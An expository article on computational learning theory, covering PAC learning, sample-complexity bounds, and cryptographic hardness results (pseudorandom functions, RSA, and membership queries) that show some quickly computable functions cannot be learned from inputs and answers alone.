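# Learning functions from inputs and answers alone: why it can be computationally hard, and what seeing the intermediate steps changes

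## What does it take to learn a function from examples?

Computational learning theory studies what an algorithm can learn from data, and how many examples and how much computing time it needs. In the basic setting, a learner receives inputs together with an unknown function's answers, and must produce a rule that predicts the answers on new inputs. Some functions are quick to compute, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify them, yet no fast algorithm can learn them from inputs and final answers alone if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A fast algorithm can sometimes learn such functions when it also sees the intermediate steps between input and answer. Much of the recent theory on this concerns language models, which can write out such steps before they answer.

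The framework for this work is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984).

### The PAC definition

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the definition researchers now use. The inputs are typically strings of n bits, and the unknown function f, called the target, labels each string 0 or 1. The learner is given in advance a concept class F that contains f, such as all the functions that some simple kind of formula can express. Each example is a pair (x, f(x)), with x drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution D. After m examples, the learner outputs a hypothesis h, its own rule for labelling inputs. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) on a fresh input x drawn from D.

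An algorithm PAC learns F if, for every target in F, every distribution D and all numbers ε and δ between 0 and 1, its hypothesis has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number ε is the accuracy parameter and δ is the confidence parameter. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner has at least a 99% chance of finding a rule that is right on at least 95% of new inputs.

Both allowances are necessary. In *PAC learning*, a university lecture, Shalev-Shwartz considers a domain with only two inputs, one of which has probability ε. The chance that m examples never include that input is (1 − ε)^m, or about e^(−εm). When ε is much smaller than 1/m, the learner will probably never see the rare input's label, so it cannot guarantee zero error. It cannot guarantee a small error with certainty either, because an unlucky sample may just repeat a single input.

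Restricting f to a known class matters just as much. If f could be any function, the labels in the sample would carry no information about the labels of other inputs, so the learner could only guess them.

### How many examples are enough

Suppose that F is finite and that the learner outputs any function in F that agrees with all the examples. Shalev-Shwartz sets out a short argument that shows how many examples the learner needs for this to work.

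Call a function in F bad if its error exceeds ε. A single random example contradicts a given bad function with probability greater than ε, so the function survives m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The class contains |F| functions, and at most that many are bad. The chance that at least one bad function survives is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, hence less than |F| · e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives

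m ≥ (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every function in F that fits the data has error at most ε. The learner can then use the first one it finds.

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, which is roughly the number of bits needed to name one function in the class. Programs 100 bits long can compute at most 2^100 different functions. The natural logarithm of 2^100 is about 69, so roughly 69/ε examples are enough. For 99% accuracy with 99% confidence, the bound is about 7,400 examples.

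Fitting the data is not enough. Kearns and Vazirani note in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* that a learner can always fit its sample by storing it in a table, at n + 1 bits per example, and answering 0 on everything else. Nobody would expect this rule to predict the answers to new inputs. The bound gives no guarantee for it either, because the logarithm of the number of possible tables grows with the sample and always exceeds εm.

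For infinite classes, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces the logarithm. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that learning a class of VC dimension d requires at least on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. Any algorithm that fits the data needs at most about ln(1/ε) times that many.

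### Computing time, circuits and depth

All these bounds assume that the learner has found a function that fits the examples. For the 100-bit programs, the obvious method is to run each program on the examples until one gives all the right answers. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs, and a machine testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Going from 100 bits to 200 roughly doubles the number of examples needed but squares the number of programs.

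Theorists therefore measure examples and computing time separately. Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs, however long it computes, while computational complexity is the time it takes to turn those examples into a rule. A class of functions is computationally hard to learn when no algorithm can find the rule in reasonable time, even if few examples would be enough. This gap between examples and computing time allows a function to be quick to compute but too hard to learn in reasonable time.

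"Reasonable" here means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size, such as n² or n³, rather than exponentially, like 2^n. Because this definition concerns growth, a claim that a class is hard to learn always refers to a family of classes, one for each n. An efficient PAC learner must run in time polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target's description. Its hypothesis must also be quick to evaluate. Otherwise, the learner could output the raw data with instructions to run the exhaustive search later.

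Theorists often describe the target functions as Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates in which each gate computes the AND, OR or NOT of its input bits and a final gate outputs the answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how long the computation takes if every gate operates as soon as its inputs are ready.

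A function can involve a lot of computation without requiring a long sequence of steps. One example is the function that tells whether an odd number of n bits are 1. A circuit can compute it with n − 1 small blocks, each of which computes the exclusive-or of two bits. A chain of blocks that combines the bits one at a time has n − 1 stages, while pairing the bits off as in a knockout tournament takes only about log₂ n. For 1,024 bits, the chain has 1,023 stages and the tournament has 10.

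Circuits of polynomial size can compute everything that a program computes in polynomial time. Each such circuit has a description of polynomial length, so the finite-class bound applies to them as it does to short programs. Servedio notes that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any of these circuits, if the learner may search for exponential time.

### What Valiant set out to do

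Exhaustive search is slow, but another method may be fast for some classes of concepts. Valiant wanted to design machines that provably learn whole classes of concepts, of a kind useful for general knowledge, in a polynomial number of steps. He defined learning as acquiring a program by any means other than explicit programming.

Valiant's learning protocol gave the learner two routines. EXAMPLES returns a random positive example, an input on which the target is 1, drawn from a fixed but arbitrary distribution. ORACLE returns the target's value on any input the learner chooses. Valiant settled on this pair to avoid two extremes. A teacher who could choose the whole sequence of examples could use two inputs as binary digits and spell out the program in code, which would amount to programming the learner. If the learner got no typical positive examples, and the target equaled 1 on only one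 input, finding that input would take an exponential search.

The 1984 definition differs from the modern one in some details. It used a single parameter h in place of ε and δ, with 1/h as both the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure. The hypothesis could miss some positive inputs but could never output 1 where the target is 0. Inputs could also leave some variables undetermined.

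Valiant proved that three classes can be learned in polynomial time. The first is k-CNF formulas, for any fixed k. These are ANDs of clauses, where each clause is an OR of at most k literals (a literal is a variable or its negation), and the learner needs only EXAMPLES. The second is monotone DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs with no negated variables, and for these the learner needs both routines. The third is expressions in which each variable appears just once. The learner recovers these exactly and without any random examples, but it needs oracles that answer more elaborate questions, and Valiant did not claim that such oracles are reasonable. He also cited cryptography as evidence that some functions that can be computed quickly cannot be learned, and suggested that in such cases a teacher would have to build up complicated concepts from simple ones.

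He left open whether monotone DNF formulas are learnable from random examples alone. The fastest algorithm that Servedio lists for learning general DNF formulas with polynomially many terms in n, under arbitrary distributions, takes time roughly 2^(n^(1/3)). Such results depend heavily on what access the learner has. Servedio's example is decision trees, which test one variable at a time and end in one of s leaves. The known algorithms take time n^(O(log s)) to learn them from random examples under an arbitrary distribution. Polynomial time is enough if the inputs are uniformly random and the learner can also get the target's value on inputs it chooses.

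### Striking out literals

Valiant's k-CNF algorithm is easiest to follow when k = 1, because each clause is then a single literal and the formula is a conjunction of literals. The learner starts with the conjunction of all 2n literals, which no input satisfies, and removes every literal that a positive example makes false. Suppose there are four variables and the target is "x₁ and not x₃".

| Positive example (x₁x₂x₃x₄) | Literals newly struck out | Literals that remain |
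|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | x₁, ¬x₁, x₂, ¬x₂, x₃, ¬x₃, x₄, ¬x₄ |
| 1100 | ¬x₁, ¬x₂, x₃, x₄ | x₁, x₂, ¬x₃, ¬x₄ |
| 1101 | ¬x₄ | x₁, x₂, ¬x₃ |
| 1001 | x₂ | x₁, ¬x₃ |

The learner never removes a literal that belongs to the target, because every positive example satisfies it. The hypothesis is therefore always at least as strict as the target, and it can err only by rejecting a positive input. After 1101, for instance, it wrongly rejects 1000 and 1001. If those inputs are common, the learner will soon see one of them and remove x₂. If they are rare, the hypothesis will rarely make this mistake.

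To turn this into a guarantee, Valiant imagined an urn with marbles of S kinds in unknown proportions. He asked how many draws it takes until the kinds not yet seen make up less than a fraction 1/h of the urn, and proved that, whatever the proportions, 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough with probability at least 1 − 1/h. In the learning problem, drawing a new kind of marble corresponds to meeting an example that strikes out at least one literal. This can happen at most 2n times, so S = 2n, and with four variables and h = 100 the bound is about 2,500 examples. The finite-class bound is lower. Only 3⁴ = 81 conjunctions exist, since each variable appears plain, negated or not at all, and 900 examples suffice at the same settings.

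With 100 variables there are 3^100 conjunctions, or about 5 × 10^47, far more than the number of 100-bit programs. By the finite-class bound, about 11,400 examples are enough for 1% error with a 1% risk of failure. The algorithm compares each example with at most 200 literals, for a total of at most about 2.3 million comparisons. The number of candidates therefore doesn't determine how long learning takes, because a learner can be fast if the structure of the class lets it discard many candidates at once.

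Parity functions are another example. A parity function computes whether an odd number of bits in some hidden subset of the input are 1. There are 2^100 parity functions on 100 bits. Each labelled example gives a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns represent which bits belong to the subset. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds a solution in polynomial time.

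### Proper, improper and weak learning

A learner is proper if its hypothesis must belong to the concept class, and improper if it may output any quickly computable rule. This difference can determine whether a class is learnable. One example is the class of 3-term DNF formulas, which are ORs of three conjunctions. Servedio sketches a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm learns them properly unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

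The proof turns a graph into a sample. Each vertex i becomes a positive example with a 0 in position i and 1s elsewhere, and each edge between i and j becomes a negative example with 0s in those two positions and 1s elsewhere. Some 3-term DNF formula fits this sample if and only if the vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is among the hardest problems in NP, and a fast proper learner would give a fast way to decide it.

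An improper learner avoids the difficulty. By the distributive law, an OR of three conjunctions equals an AND of clauses that each take one literal from each conjunction, so every 3-term DNF formula is also a 3-CNF formula. The learner can list all the possible clauses, of which there are fewer than about (2n)³, and eliminate clauses the same way it eliminated literals. The difficulty came only from the form required of the answer. The claim that improper learning is hard is much stronger, because it applies even when the learner may answer with any quickly computable rule.

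Weak learning relaxes the accuracy instead. A weak learner need only do slightly better than a coin flip, with error at most 1/2 − 1/p, where p is some polynomial in n and the size of the target. This looks like a far easier task, but Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that a class is weakly learnable in polynomial time if and only if it is learnable in the full PAC sense. His method runs the weak learner three times:

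- first on the original distribution;
- then on a reweighted one, on which the first hypothesis is right only half the time;
- finally on the inputs where the first two hypotheses disagree.

A majority vote of the three hypotheses lowers an error of a to at most 3a² − 2a³. An error of 0.4 falls to 0.352, and repeating the construction twice on its own output lowers it to 0.284 and then 0.197.

The weak learner must work on every distribution because the method repeatedly runs it on new ones. The equivalence fails if the inputs are always uniformly random. Schapire cites a result of Kearns and Valiant that monotone functions are then weakly but not strongly learnable. A function is monotone if changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from 1 to 0. The theorem also implies that if no fast algorithm can learn a class to 99.9% accuracy on every distribution, then there are distributions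 on which no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than guessing.

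## Why can some quickly computed functions not be learned from examples?

In 1984, Valiant used ciphers to give the basic reason why some quickly computed functions cannot be learned from examples. A cipher with a secret key k turns a message x into an encrypted message Eₖ(x), and anyone who has the key can do this quickly. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks messages, sees their encrypted versions, and uses the earlier results to choose the next messages. He considered a cipher that resists this attack so well that, after polynomially many requests, the attacker still cannot feasibly find an algorithm that computes Eₖ or even approximates it. Such an attacker is a learner whose examples are pairs of messages and encrypted messages. So if such a cipher exists, its encryption functions are quick to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm can learn them.

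Valiant called this "circumstantial evidence". He named no cipher with the required property and did not derive the property from any simpler assumption. He did mention a recent result showing that general circuits cannot be learned if factoring integers is hard. The description fits *How to Construct Random Functions*, by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), which first appeared as a technical memo a year before Valiant's article.

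Some later papers give Valiant too much credit. Servedio traces hardness results for improper learning back to Valiant's 1984 paper. Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, write that Valiant used pseudorandom functions to show that circuits are unlearnable if one-way functions exist. Valiant himself credits that theorem to Goldreich and colleagues in two of his later papers, *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (with Pitt) and *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (with Kearns).

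### One-way functions and pseudorandom functions

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical outputs. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, but no known algorithm for ordinary computers recovers the primes from their product in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so the theorems below assume that they do.

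A function can be hard to invert and still be predictable in some ways. The RSA cipher is a standard candidate for a one-way function, yet Goldreich and colleagues point out that anyone who knows its inverse at two points can multiply the answers to get the inverse at the product of the points. They wanted functions with no pattern that a fast algorithm could find.

A truly random function on k-bit inputs can be made by tossing k coins for each of the 2^k possible inputs and writing the results in a table. The table has no pattern, so no learner can predict an entry it has not seen, however long it computes. But the table takes k·2^k bits, about 10^32 for k = 100, which is too many to store, and almost no such function has a short program.

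A pseudorandom function is a practical substitute for a truly random one. It belongs to a family with one function fₛ for each k-bit key s, and anyone who knows s can compute fₛ quickly. To test the family, an algorithm queries a function on inputs of its choice and then outputs 0 or 1. The function is either fₛ with a random key or a truly random function. The family is pseudorandom if, for every polynomial-time algorithm, the probability of outputting 1 is almost the same in both cases, meaning that for every polynomial Q, the difference is smaller than 1/Q(k) once k is large enough.

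Goldreich and colleagues opened their paper with a challenge from Alan Turing. Turing had set up a small program on a computer in Manchester that took any sixteen-digit number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for an untried number.

### Building the functions from a tree

The construction starts with a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a random k-bit seed into 2k bits that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. As Blum notes in *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, such generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

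A generator alone does not give a function, because a function on k-bit inputs needs 2^k values and must produce any one of them quickly. An earlier generator did give quick access to bits far along its output. However, its security proof covered only one unbroken stretch of bits, and the bits might have become predictable to someone who read two distant stretches. Goldreich and colleagues avoided this problem by arranging the values as the leaves of a binary tree:

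1. Write the key s at the root.
2. Apply G to the string at each node. Write the left half of the result on the left child and the right half on the right child, and continue for k levels.
3. To compute fₛ(y), start at the root and read y one bit at a time, going left on 0 and right on 1.
4. Output the string on the leaf where the path ends.

If G₀ and G₁ denote the left and right halves of G's output, then fₛ(y₁…yₖ) = G_{yₖ}(…G_{y₂}(G_{y₁}(s))…).

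A toy version with k = 2 shows the procedure, although seeds this short give no security. Suppose G(01) = 1100, G(11) = 0010 and G(00) = 1001, and the key is 01. The root's children are then 11 and 00, and the leaves are as follows.

| Input | Path from the root | Output | First bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 → 11 → 00 | 00 | 0 |
| 01 | 01 → 11 → 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 01 → 00 → 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 11 | 01 → 00 → 01 | 01 | 0 |

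With k = 100 the tree has about 1.3 × 10^30 leaves, but computing any one of them takes only 100 applications of G, so nobody has to build the whole tree.

Keeping only the first bit of each leaf gives a learning problem with labels of 0 and 1. The concept class contains at most 2^100 functions, one for each key. So, as with the 100-bit programs, about 7,400 examples are enough for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence, if the learner has time to try every key.

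### Why a learner would break the generator

If a fast algorithm could learn these functions to that standard, someone could use it to test whether an unknown function is pseudorandom or truly random. The tester gets the function's labels on random inputs, gives these examples to the algorithm, and checks the resulting hypothesis on one fresh random input. If the function is pseudorandom, the hypothesis is right at least 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99). If it is truly random, the fresh input's label is a new coin flip, so any hypothesis is right half the time. With 7,400 examples and 100-bit inputs, the chance that the fresh input repeats one of the examples is less than 1 in 10^26.

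To show that such a tester would defeat the generator, Goldreich and colleagues used a series of mixed trees, numbered from 0 to k. In tree i, coin flips determine every string at level i, and G computes everything below that level. Tree 0 has a random root, so it gives the pseudorandom function with a random key. In tree k, the leaves are coin flips, so it gives a truly random function. When k is 100, the tester's success rate changes by at least 48 percentage points between tree 0 and tree 100, so the average change over the 100 steps is at least 0.48 points per step.

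Neighbouring trees differ in only one way. In tree i, each pair of siblings at level i + 1 is the output of G on a random seed, while in tree i + 1 it is 2k coin flips. This makes it possible to test a batch of 2k-bit strings whose origin is unknown:

- Pick a level i at random, from 0 to k − 1.
- Cut each string in half and write the halves on a pair of siblings at level i + 1.
- Compute the levels below with G, and run the tester on the resulting function.

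The tester uses tree i if the strings came from G and tree i + 1 if they came from coin flips, so its verdicts differ between the two cases by 0.48 points on average. This advantage is small, but in general it is at least one over a polynomial, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out. A weak learner makes the initial gap smaller but leads to the same contradiction.

A level of the tree can have exponentially many nodes, but the tester makes only polynomially many queries. So the simulation can assign a string to a pair of siblings when a query first passes through that pair, and record the string to keep later answers consistent.

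The proof also holds when the learner chooses its own inputs. With this bookkeeping, the simulation can answer any query, in any order, including queries that depend on earlier answers, and the comparison of neighbouring trees doesn't require random inputs. The theorem therefore rules out even weak, improper learning with membership queries, the kind of question that Valiant's ORACLE answers. This result holds when the final test uses uniformly random inputs, so the difficulty doesn't come from an unusual distribution.

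Goldreich and colleagues also described a stronger exam. After its queries, the algorithm chooses an input it has not queried. It then receives a random string and the function's value on that input, in random order, and must pick out the true value. No polynomial-time algorithm can do this noticeably better than by guessing. The paper compares this with physics, where one might hope to succeed because the laws of nature are simple, experimenters can choose their experiments, and approximate laws are good enough. If one-way functions exist, those advantages do not suffice in general.

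The proof depends on the strings inside the tree staying hidden. Blum designed a class in which each example reveals some of them. Whenever the path to a leaf turns left, the example includes the string on the right child that the path passed. Anyone can use these strings to compute all the leaves further to the right. The learner therefore only has to keep the leftmost positive example, and (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) examples are enough, or about 460 for 99% accuracy and confidence. Leaves further to the left remain unpredictable, so a polynomial-time learner gets nearly half of them wrong if an adversary presents the leaves from right to left and asks for a prediction on each.

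### RSA as a learning problem

The tree shows that no fast algorithm learns all circuits of polynomial size. But these circuits can compute anything a fast program can, and learning theorists were mostly interested in much simpler classes. Kearns and Valiant therefore looked for the simplest functions that cryptography makes hard to learn.

The argument starts from public-key encryption. Alice publishes a rule for encrypting messages and keeps the key for decrypting them. Bob uses the rule to write to Alice, and Eve intercepts the ciphertext. Eve already knows how to encrypt, so she wants to learn the decryption function. She can make her own examples by choosing messages, encrypting them and recording each ciphertext with its message. If such examples were enough to learn decryption, Eve could read Bob's messages. The learning problem is still fair, because Alice's key determines a small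 circuit for decryption.

In the RSA cipher, Alice multiplies two primes p and q to get N, and publishes N and an exponent e. She chooses a secret exponent d so that ed leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Bob encrypts x as x^e mod N, the remainder when x^e is divided by N. Alice recovers x by raising the ciphertext to the power d modulo N.

If p = 3 and q = 11, then N = 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. With e = 3, Alice can use d = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 20. If Bob's message is x = 5, the ciphertext is 26, the remainder when 5³ = 125 is divided by 33.

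Each input in Kearns and Valiant's learning problem includes N, e, and a list containing the ciphertext, its square, the square of that, and so on, all modulo N. In this case the list begins 26, 16, 25, which are the first, second and fourth powers of 26 modulo 33. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, Alice multiplies these three numbers and gets 10,400, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 33. The label is the lowest bit of the message, which is 1 because 5 is odd.

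The extra powers reveal no new information, because anyone can compute them from the ciphertext. With them, Alice needs to compute only a single product instead of a long chain of squarings, so a very shallow circuit can find the label.

Making examples requires only the public key. Eve chooses x first, so she knows the label before she computes the input:

| Message Eve chooses | Ciphertext | Its square | Its fourth power | Label |
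|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 16 | 25 | 1 |
| 7 | 13 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 17 | 25 | 31 | 0 |

Suppose a fast weak learner exists for a class that contains these decryption functions. Eve runs it on examples she made herself, and it returns a hypothesis h that is slightly more accurate than random guessing. When she intercepts a real ciphertext, she computes its powers and applies h to guess the lowest bit of Bob's message.

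### Why one bit is enough

Eve could recover the whole message if she could predict a single bit of it. This is easiest to see when she can predict the lowest bit perfectly. If x is the message, multiplying its ciphertext by 2^e modulo N gives the ciphertext of 2x mod N. If x is below N/2, then 2x mod N is 2x, which is even. If x is above N/2, it is 2x − N, which is odd because N is odd. Eve can therefore use the lowest bit of the doubled message to find which half of the range contains x, and each further doubling halves the range again.

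For the ciphertext 26, Eve multiplies by 2³ = 8 each time:

| Ciphertext after multiplying | Lowest bit of its message | What Eve now knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | x is below 16.5 |
| 14 | 0 | x is below 8.25 |
| 13 | 1 | x is between 4.125 and 8.25 |
| 5 | 0 | x is between 4.125 and 6.19 |
| 7 | 0 | x is between 4.125 and 5.16 |

The only whole number left is 5. For a modulus of 2,048 bits, the same method takes about 2,048 predictions.

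A weak learner that guesses right, say, 51% of the time will almost certainly get some of the steps wrong. Kearns and Valiant therefore use a 1988 theorem by Alexi and colleagues, which shows how to recover the whole message by combining guesses about many related ciphertexts. This method works for any predictor whose success rate exceeds one half by at least one over a polynomial, so weakly learning the lowest bit is as hard as breaking RSA.

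Kearns and Valiant also gave similar reductions for factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and for recognising quadratic residues, the numbers that are squares modulo N. For quadratic residues, the examples are harder to make. Squaring a random number gives a positive example, but a negative example requires some number that is not a square, and Eve cannot be sure she has one. She can pick a candidate from a set in which half the numbers are squares. If the candidate is a square, all her negative examples have the wrong label and the learner may return nonsense. She therefore trains the learner repeatedly with new candidates and tests each hypothesis until she finds one that works.

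### Formulas, automata and threshold circuits

The decryption circuits are simple enough to fit inside several classes that learning theorists had hoped to learn. Kearns and Valiant proved that a polynomial-time weak learner for any one of the following classes would break RSA, factor Blum integers and recognise quadratic residues:

- Boolean formulas of polynomial size. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate.
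- Deterministic finite automata of polynomial size. An automaton reads its input once, bit by bit, and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in.
- Threshold circuits of polynomial size and some constant depth. Their gates output 1 when at least a certain number of their inputs are 1, and Kearns and Valiant describe such circuits as simplified neural networks.

These results also hold for improper learners. The result for formulas holds even for formulas without negations in which each variable appears at most once. Valiant's 1984 algorithm learned expressions of this kind by asking elaborate questions, which random examples alone evidently cannot replace.

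The reductions work for any function that is easy to compute and hard to invert without a secret key, but easy to invert with it. If a concept class contains the inverse of such a function, no polynomial-time algorithm learns the class. Anyone can produce examples of the inverse by computing the function forward, so a successful learner would invert the function without the key.

The hard distribution puts all its probability on correctly formed RSA examples, so a learner may still do well on other data. The theorem rules out only an algorithm that learns formulas, automata or threshold circuits on every distribution, as PAC learning requires.

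The theorems also limit how well a fast algorithm can compress data. A rule that fits a large sample and is much shorter than the sample will probably predict new labels well, so a fast way to find such rules would be a fast way to learn. Suppose the sample has S bits and the smallest formula that fits it has size M. Kearns and Valiant showed that, for every fixed α ≥ 1 and β < 1, finding any quickly computable rule of size at most M^α · S^β that fits the sample is as hard as their cryptographic problems. The same is true for automata and threshold circuits. Threshold circuits are simplified neural networks, so allowing the learner a much larger network of this kind than necessary does not make it easy to find weights that fit every sample.

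### When only the form of the answer is hard

Most earlier hardness results, such as the one that links 3-term DNF formulas to graph colouring, concerned only proper learning. Pitt and Valiant proved that proper learning is hard even with two terms. They used the problem of dividing a set into two parts so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within either part.

Learning a target with k terms, where k is at least 4, stays hard even when the learner may use up to 2k − 3 terms. For example, learning a 4-term formula is still NP-hard when the learner may answer with five terms. But the difficulty disappears when the learner may answer with a k-CNF formula.

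Pitt and Valiant found the same contrast in rules that count features, such as "an animal is an elephant if it has at least 5 of these 12 features". Finding a rule of exactly this form is NP-hard, because the learner must decide whether each feature counts. A polynomial-time algorithm exists if the learner may instead give each feature any real number as a weight.

These results assume only that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP, which is a weaker assumption than the cryptographic ones. But they prove less, because an answer in another form may be easy to find. Both kinds of result need some assumption because, as Pitt and Valiant observe, most reasonable classes would be learnable if P equalled NP.

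### When the learner may ask questions

The computer scientist Dana Angluin had found a polynomial-time algorithm for learning finite automata, which Kearns and Valiant proved hard to learn from random examples. The results do not conflict, because Angluin's learner can ask two kinds of question, described in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*. A membership query asks whether the automaton accepts a particular string. An equivalence query proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a string on which it is wrong.

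Membership queries let the learner tell the automaton's states apart. If adding the same ending to two strings produces different answers, the original strings lead to different states. The learner can test this by submitting both extended strings. A random sample rarely contains such pairs, since two random 100-bit strings have the same last 50 bits with probability about 1 in 10^15. The learner builds an automaton from the states it has told apart, and each counterexample helps it find another. According to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, the number of queries is polynomial in the size of the smallest correct automaton and the length of the counterexamples.

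Random examples can replace the equivalence queries. The learner tests its proposed automaton on a fresh sample, and any error serves as a counterexample. If the automaton makes no errors on a large enough sample, it is probably approximately correct. The advantage over learning from random examples alone therefore comes from the membership queries.

The RSA reduction also fails if the learner can make queries, meaning that it can choose inputs and ask for their answers. Eve can label her own examples because she chooses each message before encrypting it. If the learner asks about an input she did not make, she would have to decrypt it to answer, which she cannot do. A learner that got correct answers to such queries could recover messages by the halving method above. To show that a class stays hard to learn with queries, one needs a cipher that remains secure against an attacker who can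 have other ciphertexts decrypted.

In 1991, Angluin and Kharitonov used ciphers for which an attacker cannot guess the encrypted bit noticeably better than by chance, even after requesting any decryptions they like before receiving the challenge ciphertext. Under the same assumptions as Kearns and Valiant, they proved that general Boolean formulas, threshold circuits of sufficiently large constant depth, and unions and intersections of several finite automata cannot be learned in polynomial time, even with membership queries.

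Queries help a learner with one automaton but not with several. An automaton reads its input only once, so the proof that automata are hard to learn uses inputs that repeat the same string many times. The copies always match in the random examples, but a learner with queries can submit inputs whose copies differ. To keep the cipher's protection, the target must reject all of these inputs. A single automaton of polynomial size cannot check that all the copies agree, but several automata can divide the checking among them.

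A similar boundary exists for formulas. With membership queries, a fast algorithm can learn formulas in which each variable appears once. If variables may appear three times, the problem is as hard as learning general formulas. Angluin and Kharitonov proved this by replacing each occurrence of a variable with a separate copy. The original formula then uses each copy once, and a check that all the copies agree uses each copy two more times.

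They had no proof that CNF and DNF formulas are hard to learn, but they gave evidence that queries would not help. Their argument uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. They modify a formula so that it outputs 1 only on inputs that carry a valid signature. A query about an unsigned string therefore always returns 0. The learner cannot forge a signature for a new string, so the only signed strings it can query are ones it has already seen, whose labels it knows.

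It follows that, if there are one-way functions that no polynomial-size circuits can invert, CNF and DNF formulas are either learnable without queries or unlearnable even with them. Here "learnable without queries" has the slightly restricted meaning of learnable when the target and the distribution both have polynomial-size descriptions. The argument also uses distributions that the learner may be unable to sample for itself, and Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether queries help when the learner can sample the distribution.

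Servedio, however, describes an algorithm by Jackson that learns DNF formulas in polynomial time with membership queries when the inputs are uniformly random. The method Servedio gives for random examples alone takes time n^(O(log(n/ε))) for formulas with polynomially many terms. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, also observe that queries often speed up learning, particularly for a specific distribution.

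Queries help most when a function depends on only k of its n input bits. The learner can change individual bits to find out which ones matter, and can learn the function in time polynomial in n and 2^k. With uniformly random examples, the fastest algorithm Servedio lists takes time roughly n^(0.6k). If 10 of 1,000 bits matter, 2^k is about 1,000 and n^(0.6k) is 10^18.

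## Is it the length of the computation that makes learning hard?

The length of a computation does not by itself determine whether a function is hard to learn from inputs and answers. Some functions that need only a few parallel steps are hard to learn, and some that need millions of steps are easy. Yet a common explanation for these hardness results is that too much happens between the input and the answer. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, writes that learning from inputs and labels becomes very hard, or even impossible, when producing the labels takes a complex computation, because the learner never sees the intermediate steps. Malach does not define "complex" there, but if it means "long", which is a natural reading, the functions above are counterexamples.

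### Taking the long chain out of RSA

RSA decryption normally takes about 2,000 successive squarings for a 2,048-bit modulus. Kearns and Valiant put the squares into the input, which leaves only a product of at most 2,048 numbers to compute. Multiplying the numbers in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on, takes 11 rounds. Kearns and Valiant used a more refined circuit for the product, so the total depth grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. Including the squares makes the input much longer, about 4.2 million bits for a modulus of this size.

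Learning the function is still as hard as breaking RSA. This also counts against the second half of Malach's explanation. The learner sees a long list of intermediate values from the decryption, but these values are squares that do not depend on Alice's secret exponent, so they do not help. The exponent only determines which squares to multiply.

### Pseudorandom functions of constant depth

The tree of Goldreich and colleagues contains a chain too, because computing one leaf takes k applications of the generator, one after another. Naor and Reingold, in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, found functions that avoid it. They work with the powers of a number g modulo a large prime P, chosen so that the powers repeat after Q steps, where Q is also a large prime. The key consists of n + 1 random numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ below Q. With h = g^(a₀), the value on an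 input x₁…xₙ is essentially

f(x) = h^E mod P,

where E is the product of those aᵢ for which xᵢ = 1. In a toy version, P = 23, Q = 11, g = 2 and the key is (3, 2, 5, 7), so h = 2³ = 8.

| Input | Numbers selected | E modulo 11 | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | 1 | 8 |
| 101 | 2 and 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 110 | 2 and 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 111 | 2, 5 and 7 | 4 | 2 |

One way to compute f is to start from h and read the input one bit at a time, raising the current number to the power aᵢ whenever xᵢ is 1. For the input 101, the successive values are 8, 18, 18 and 6. This computation follows a path through a tree, much like the earlier construction, and takes n sequential steps.

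The function f also has a shorter computation, which first multiplies the selected numbers to get E, then writes E in binary and multiplies the matching powers from the list h, h², h⁴ and so on. For 101, E = 3 = 1 + 2, so the product is 8 × 18 = 144, and the answer is its remainder, 6. The powers of h depend only on the key, so they can be built into the circuit. Threshold circuits can multiply many numbers in constant depth, so they can compute f in a number of layers that does not grow with n.

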